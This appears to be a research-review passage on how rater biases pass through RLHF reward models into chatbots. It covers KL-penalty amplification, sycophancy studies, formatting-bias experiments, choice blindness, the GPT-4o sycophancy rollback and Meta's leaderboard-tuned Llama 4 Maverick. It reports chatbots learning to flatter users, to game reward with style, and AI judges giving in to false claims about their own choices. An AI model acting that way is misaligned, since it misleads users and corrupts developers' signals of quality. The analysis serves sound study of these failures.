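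A reward model can learn a bias tied to style. If raters add 0.3 to the appeal of any answer with headings, the model predicts their votes best by adding 0.3 to the scores of those answers.

A brand effect could enter the reward model in the same way, even though the model never receives the company's name. Raters who favour a company, and who see its name or recognise its answers, will tend to vote for its typical phrases and layout. A rival's chatbot could then earn reward by imitating that style. This is an inference from how reward models work, and the size of the effect would depend on how often raters identify the company.

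Carryover can also become a style bias. If users who have just chosen a long answer go on to favour long answers, the reward model can learn from their votes to score long answers higher.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Developers rarely train a chatbot to maximise reward alone, because it could drift into odd text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, the aim is to maximise

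Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here y is a possible answer, r(y) is its reward, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and π(y) is the trained model's probability. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y),

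r(y) − λ ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − λ,

must therefore be the same for every answer. This means that ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] equals r(y)/λ plus a constant, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ).

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers have some trait, such as a cheerful opening, and that the trait adds 0.3 to the reward while everything else is equal. Training multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.3/λ). With λ = 0.1, the factor is exp(3), or about 20, so the odds rise from 1:9 to about 20:9. After training, the trait appears in 69% of answers.

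| Penalty weight λ | Factor applied to the odds | Answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98% |

A push of 0.3 means that raters choose the trait in 57% of otherwise even comparisons. When λ is 1, training raises the odds of the trait by the same factor as the raters' preference. A smaller λ exaggerates that preference. Raters choosing between two answers also can't show that they want a cheerful opening only occasionally.

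The formula amplifies differences in quality just as strongly, so a style bias matters most where style is the easier way to gain reward. A chatbot can add headings to any answer, but its knowledge limits how accurate it can be. Random errors in the votes give little protection. If they reversed 10% of votes, the reward for the trait would fall from 0.3 to about 0.24, but the trait would still reach 55% of answers, and the rewards for accuracy would shrink too.

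These figures describe an ideal end point, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. The effect of a given λ also depends on the reward model's scale.

### A formal account of sycophancy

The same mathematics can explain why chatbots sometimes become more sycophantic after training on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and ask when training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse it. If a share p of the starting model's answers endorse the belief, the change in that share is

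p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) among answers that endorse the belief, m₀ is the same average among the rest, and Z is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. In the earlier example, p = 0.1, m₁ = 20.1 and m₀ = 1, so the formula gives a change of 0.59, which takes the share from 10% to 69%.

The factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase small when the starting model rarely endorses the mistake. If one in a thousand of its answers endorses the mistake, multiplying the odds by twenty raises that share to only about 2%.

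Because the formula averages exponentials, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones. For example, if all corrections score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 5% score 0.5, agreeing answers score lower than corrections on average. With λ = 1, training reduces agreement from 10% of answers to 9.5%. With λ = 0.1, it raises agreement to 46%, because the trained chatbot gives the few high-scoring agreeing answers much more often. A developer who compared only average rewards would not predict this increase.

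Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward for agreement back to the votes. The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the model fits the votes perfectly, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction exactly when raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in those comparisons are above zero.

To measure how often reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake, researchers added user mistakes to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

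They then tested whether these gaps predict behaviour using best-of-N, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the rest. Optimising for reward therefore made answers more truthful on most prompts but less truthful on a large minority.

The 30% to 40% figure doesn't measure raters' bias directly. A reward model may score a false answer highly because raters liked agreement, or because the model can't identify the right answer. Shapira and colleagues did not collect new votes that could separate these causes.

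They conjecture that votes from people judging answers to their own questions produce more sycophantic chatbots than votes from independent raters. Their reasoning is that a rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will probably prefer the answer that agrees with it, and a rater is most likely to share the mistake if they wrote the prompt. On Arena the voter always wrote the prompt, which may make them a worse judge of whether its premise is true. A developer could test the conjecture by having both kinds of rater judge the same pairs.

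Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting λ × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever this amount is positive. In the simple example, it is 0.1 × ln 20.1, or 0.3, equal to the bias. Of the corrections that stop agreement from rising, this one changes the trained chatbot least. It requires a reliable way to detect both the user's mistake and the chatbot's agreement with it, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

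### How few biased examples are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a formatting bias from the preference data to the finished chatbot. They started with 71,600 AI-judged comparisons from which they had removed every answer with the format being tested. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that one used lists or bold text, and always labelled the formatted one as the winner. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in format.

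| Extra biased pairs | Chose the version with lists | Chose the version with bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

For lists, 0.14% was only about 100 pairs, but the design made the bias unusually easy to learn. The extra pairs were the reward model's only evidence about the format, the two answers in each pair differed only in format, and the labels were completely one-sided. In Arena's votes, lists appear in many winning and losing answers, which also differ in content. Biased votes amounting to 1% of Arena's total therefore might not have the same effect.

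The percentages are also a poor measure of the size of the bias. A rater with a slight preference for lists will choose them slightly more than half the time, whereas a reward model always picks the answer with the higher score. If a list adds even 0.01 to an answer's score, the reward model will choose the answer with the list in every pair that is otherwise identical.

One of the existing reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested was trained on 700,000 comparisons from many sources. In that data, bold text appeared in 2.4% of winning answers and 1.7% of losing ones, but the model picked the bold version in 95.5% of the test pairs. Emojis were slightly more common among losing answers, and the model picked the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

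A tiny but consistent advantage has a large effect in best-of-N sampling. If 10% of a chatbot's answers use bold text and all its answers would otherwise score the same, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will use bold about 81% of the time, however small the extra reward for bold.

Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots with these reward models. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse. They used it with a penalty weight of 0.1. All the resulting chatbots used more lists and bold text than the chatbot they started from, even when the reward model had received no deliberately biased pairs.

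The effect was stronger when the chatbot kept writing new answers during training for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it used about as much formatting as a chatbot trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and further rounds increased its formatting. The new answers show which formats earn reward, and training then makes the chatbot use those formats more.

Deleting formatted examples is a poor remedy for format bias. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the data. The reward model no longer favoured either format, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

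Training a reward model to produce two scores that together predict the votes worked better. Training ties one score to the amount of formatting and keeps the other unrelated to it, so a developer can use the second score alone. With an adjustment for rare formats, the preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose slightly. This method is roughly equivalent to style control on a leaderboard, and it can likewise remove credit for formatting that improves a response.

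### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences that developers train models on. The experiment used a choice-blindness test, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices.

Fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of these choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a request for a reason. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

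On a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant picked an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Only 21% of the explanations drew on the answer that the page had substituted. Another 34.5% matched the answer the person had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Some participants may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap, and others may have noticed but not bothered to report it. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

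The site recorded each choice before the swap, so the swaps did not corrupt any votes. Wu treats the result as a sign that preferences are unstable, but a person who overlooks a swap could still make the same choice if they saw the pair again. Showing each pair twice would have tested stability more directly. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of these pairs were probably hard to choose between.

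### What random errors do to a reward model

Wu separately simulated the effect of wrong labels, using 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic HH. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average gap in reward between winning and losing answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

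The formula for random reversals predicts 25% for closely matched answers, which lies between Wu's two results. It also explains why accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong, and by 4.5 with 30% wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random errors shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order much.

A halved reward gap may matter little if every gap shrinks in proportion, because a developer could undo the change by halving the penalty weight, and best-of-N sampling would still pick the same responses. But with 10% of labels wrong, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of test pairs.

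The errors also changed how strongly the scores were related to answer length. In the smaller model, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels wrong and 0.29 with 30% wrong. At 50%, when the labels carried no information, this correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39.

Noise in the votes can therefore strengthen a style bias, though Wu's results don't establish why. Perhaps length is so easy to detect that a reward model keeps using it when subtler signs of quality become unreliable. If noise has the same effect on larger reward models, carryover could lead chatbots to give longer answers even if it doesn't itself favour long answers.

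Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps (the close calls) in one version of a test, and the 30% with the largest gaps (the clear cases) in another. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the clear cases left it largely intact. The smaller model changed its verdict on 40% of test pairs after Wu reversed the close calls, compared with 23% after the clear cases.

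Carryover is also likely to be strongest on close calls, as the umpires' decisions suggest. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while a rater who could not tell two answers apart at all would get the label wrong only half the time. Carryover on close calls should therefore do less harm than this experiment suggests.

Finally, Wu tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers as the judge. Choosing the best of 64 with the undamaged model raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of wrong labels rose and disappeared at 50%.

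The zero at 50% is to be expected, because those labels carry no information. Wu also reports that even this useless reward model's top score rose as the number of candidates grew. That must happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The result is still a useful warning, because a developer who watched only the reward would see what looked like steady progress. The test is also limited because no people judged the chosen answers.

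AI judges may not be a safe replacement for human raters. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when they could see their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, without reasoning, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead said that the other answer was much better, the 13 models with valid results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

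### What swapped choices say about carryover

Wu did not measure whether one vote affects the next, so the 91% figure isn't a rate of carryover. It could even mean that one kind of carryover is weaker, because a rater who barely remembers which answer won has little reason to stay loyal to it. But a raised standard or a habit of switching sides can still affect a vote when the rater doesn't clearly remember the previous one.

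In earlier choice-blindness research that Wu cites, by contrast, misleading people about which face they had preferred influenced their later choices. This agrees with the evidence that people like something more when they believe they chose it. On Arena, learning which company won might therefore affect later votes even after voters have forgotten their reasons for the first vote.

A small change to Wu's experiment could test whether raters' mistaken beliefs about their choices carry over to later votes. After a swap, the rater would judge a new pair in which one answer shares the style of the answer they believe they chose. If these raters favour that style more often than raters who saw no swap, the belief has carried over. Their real tastes can't explain the difference, because they originally chose the other answer.

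### Throwing out inconsistent raters

Removing raters who give unstable judgments can change the result, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position*. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent half of the raters flipped the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average.

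It is less clear that the remaining verdicts were better. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. If someone carefully separates mild prompts from dangerous ones on the same theme, their ratings will vary more than those of someone who rates them all near 100. The filter may therefore have removed some of the more careful raters.

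The verdicts also depended on which raters voted. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Some of those changes would probably occur with any smaller group of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence of instability from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI conversations. One person was shown the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the AI's reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Carryover could produce this, because a plain greeting might look worse after an excellent answer than after a poor one. Ghafouri and colleagues did not examine what came before each rating, and they attribute most cases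 like this to people who had no real opinion. These are also ratings of single answers, so votes between two greetings might be steadier.

### Stress as a possible source of bias

A rater's earlier work might also affect votes through mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressed or distressed raters favour answers that comfort the user at once, offer unconditional support and delay practical advice. Distress could carry over from an earlier task if the same workers label violent or abusive material and then compare chatbot answers. It could also come from distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves.

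Biased votes could change how a chatbot answers. Suppose a share f of votes comes from raters in a state that raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall chance of choosing that answer then rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even comparison becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the comforting answer's reward. If training penalizes departures from the original model with a weight of 0.1, a rewarded trait that appeared in 10% of answers would then appear in about 27%. Adding raters would not reduce the bias if the new ones worked under the same conditions.

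This is a hypothesis without direct evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers as examples. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they found little about people who compare chatbot answers. The evidence also doesn't show how often workers move between the two jobs.

The proposed audit would give a chatbot 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and requests on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. It would measure features such as how early an answer offers comfort and how much comfort it gives relative to advice. A pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable by comparing three versions of one openly available model from successive stages of training.

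Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that such an audit can describe a chatbot's manner but can't trace it to stressed raters. A developer may want a chatbot to comfort people in distress, and calm raters may want this too. Records from annotation companies would be more informative because they could show whether the same person's choices change after a shift spent on disturbing material, as long as the comparisons after such shifts resemble those after ordinary ones.

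### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began to reverse the update on 28 April because the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI explains that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In the formula, r(y) became a sum of several rewards, and agreeable answers gained more from the new reward than they lost under the old one. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

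OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, but their feedback did not reveal the problem because they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

The case is good evidence that a signal from users can help make a chatbot worse while their feedback still looks favourable. It is weaker evidence about what sways raters, because users gave a thumbs up or down to single answers rather than choosing between two, and OpenAI changed several things at once without publishing the effect of each. The results also don't show that flattery made people think the answers were more accurate, as a halo effect would. People may have just enjoyed the encouragement.

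Amplification could reconcile the backlash, the favourable trial, and the experiment in which people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Users might slightly prefer a little more agreement when answers are fairly neutral. A reward model that learns from this that more agreement is better would keep rewarding agreement well past the point where people tire of it. OpenAI has not published the data needed to check this explanation.

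The company promised to change how it uses such feedback. It said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before releases, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users look good. The last change matters most here because more votes from people with the same bias can't reveal the bias in the earlier votes.

### The version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

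Meta released the Llama 4 models in the same month. In its announcement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Meta reported an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version to the site, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said it would update its policies.

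According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the benchmark's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta replied that it was experimenting with several. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the answers in the published battles were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

This is clear evidence that a developer tuned a model to win votes, and the high score suggests that the tuning worked, but we can't tell from this which feature won the votes. The version's fall in the rankings under Arena's controls for style and tone is consistent with a style advantage, but it doesn't distinguish that advantage from the value of any extra content in the longer answers.

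It is also unclear whose preferences shaped the model. According to the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Meta said it used public, licensed and AI-generated data and had no people create new data for its model. That statement may not cover the experimental version. Meta could have used public votes, judgments by an AI, or the scores of the many private versions it tested on Arena. Using any of these would reward what some group of raters, or an AI imitating them, had liked.

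Researchers could take the experimental version's answers from the published battles, rewrite them in a plain style without changing the facts, and have new raters compare both the original and plain answers with those of the original opponents. If the plain answers won less often, voters had rewarded the style. If raters also missed more errors in the original answers than in the plain ones, part of the style's advantage came from a halo effect.
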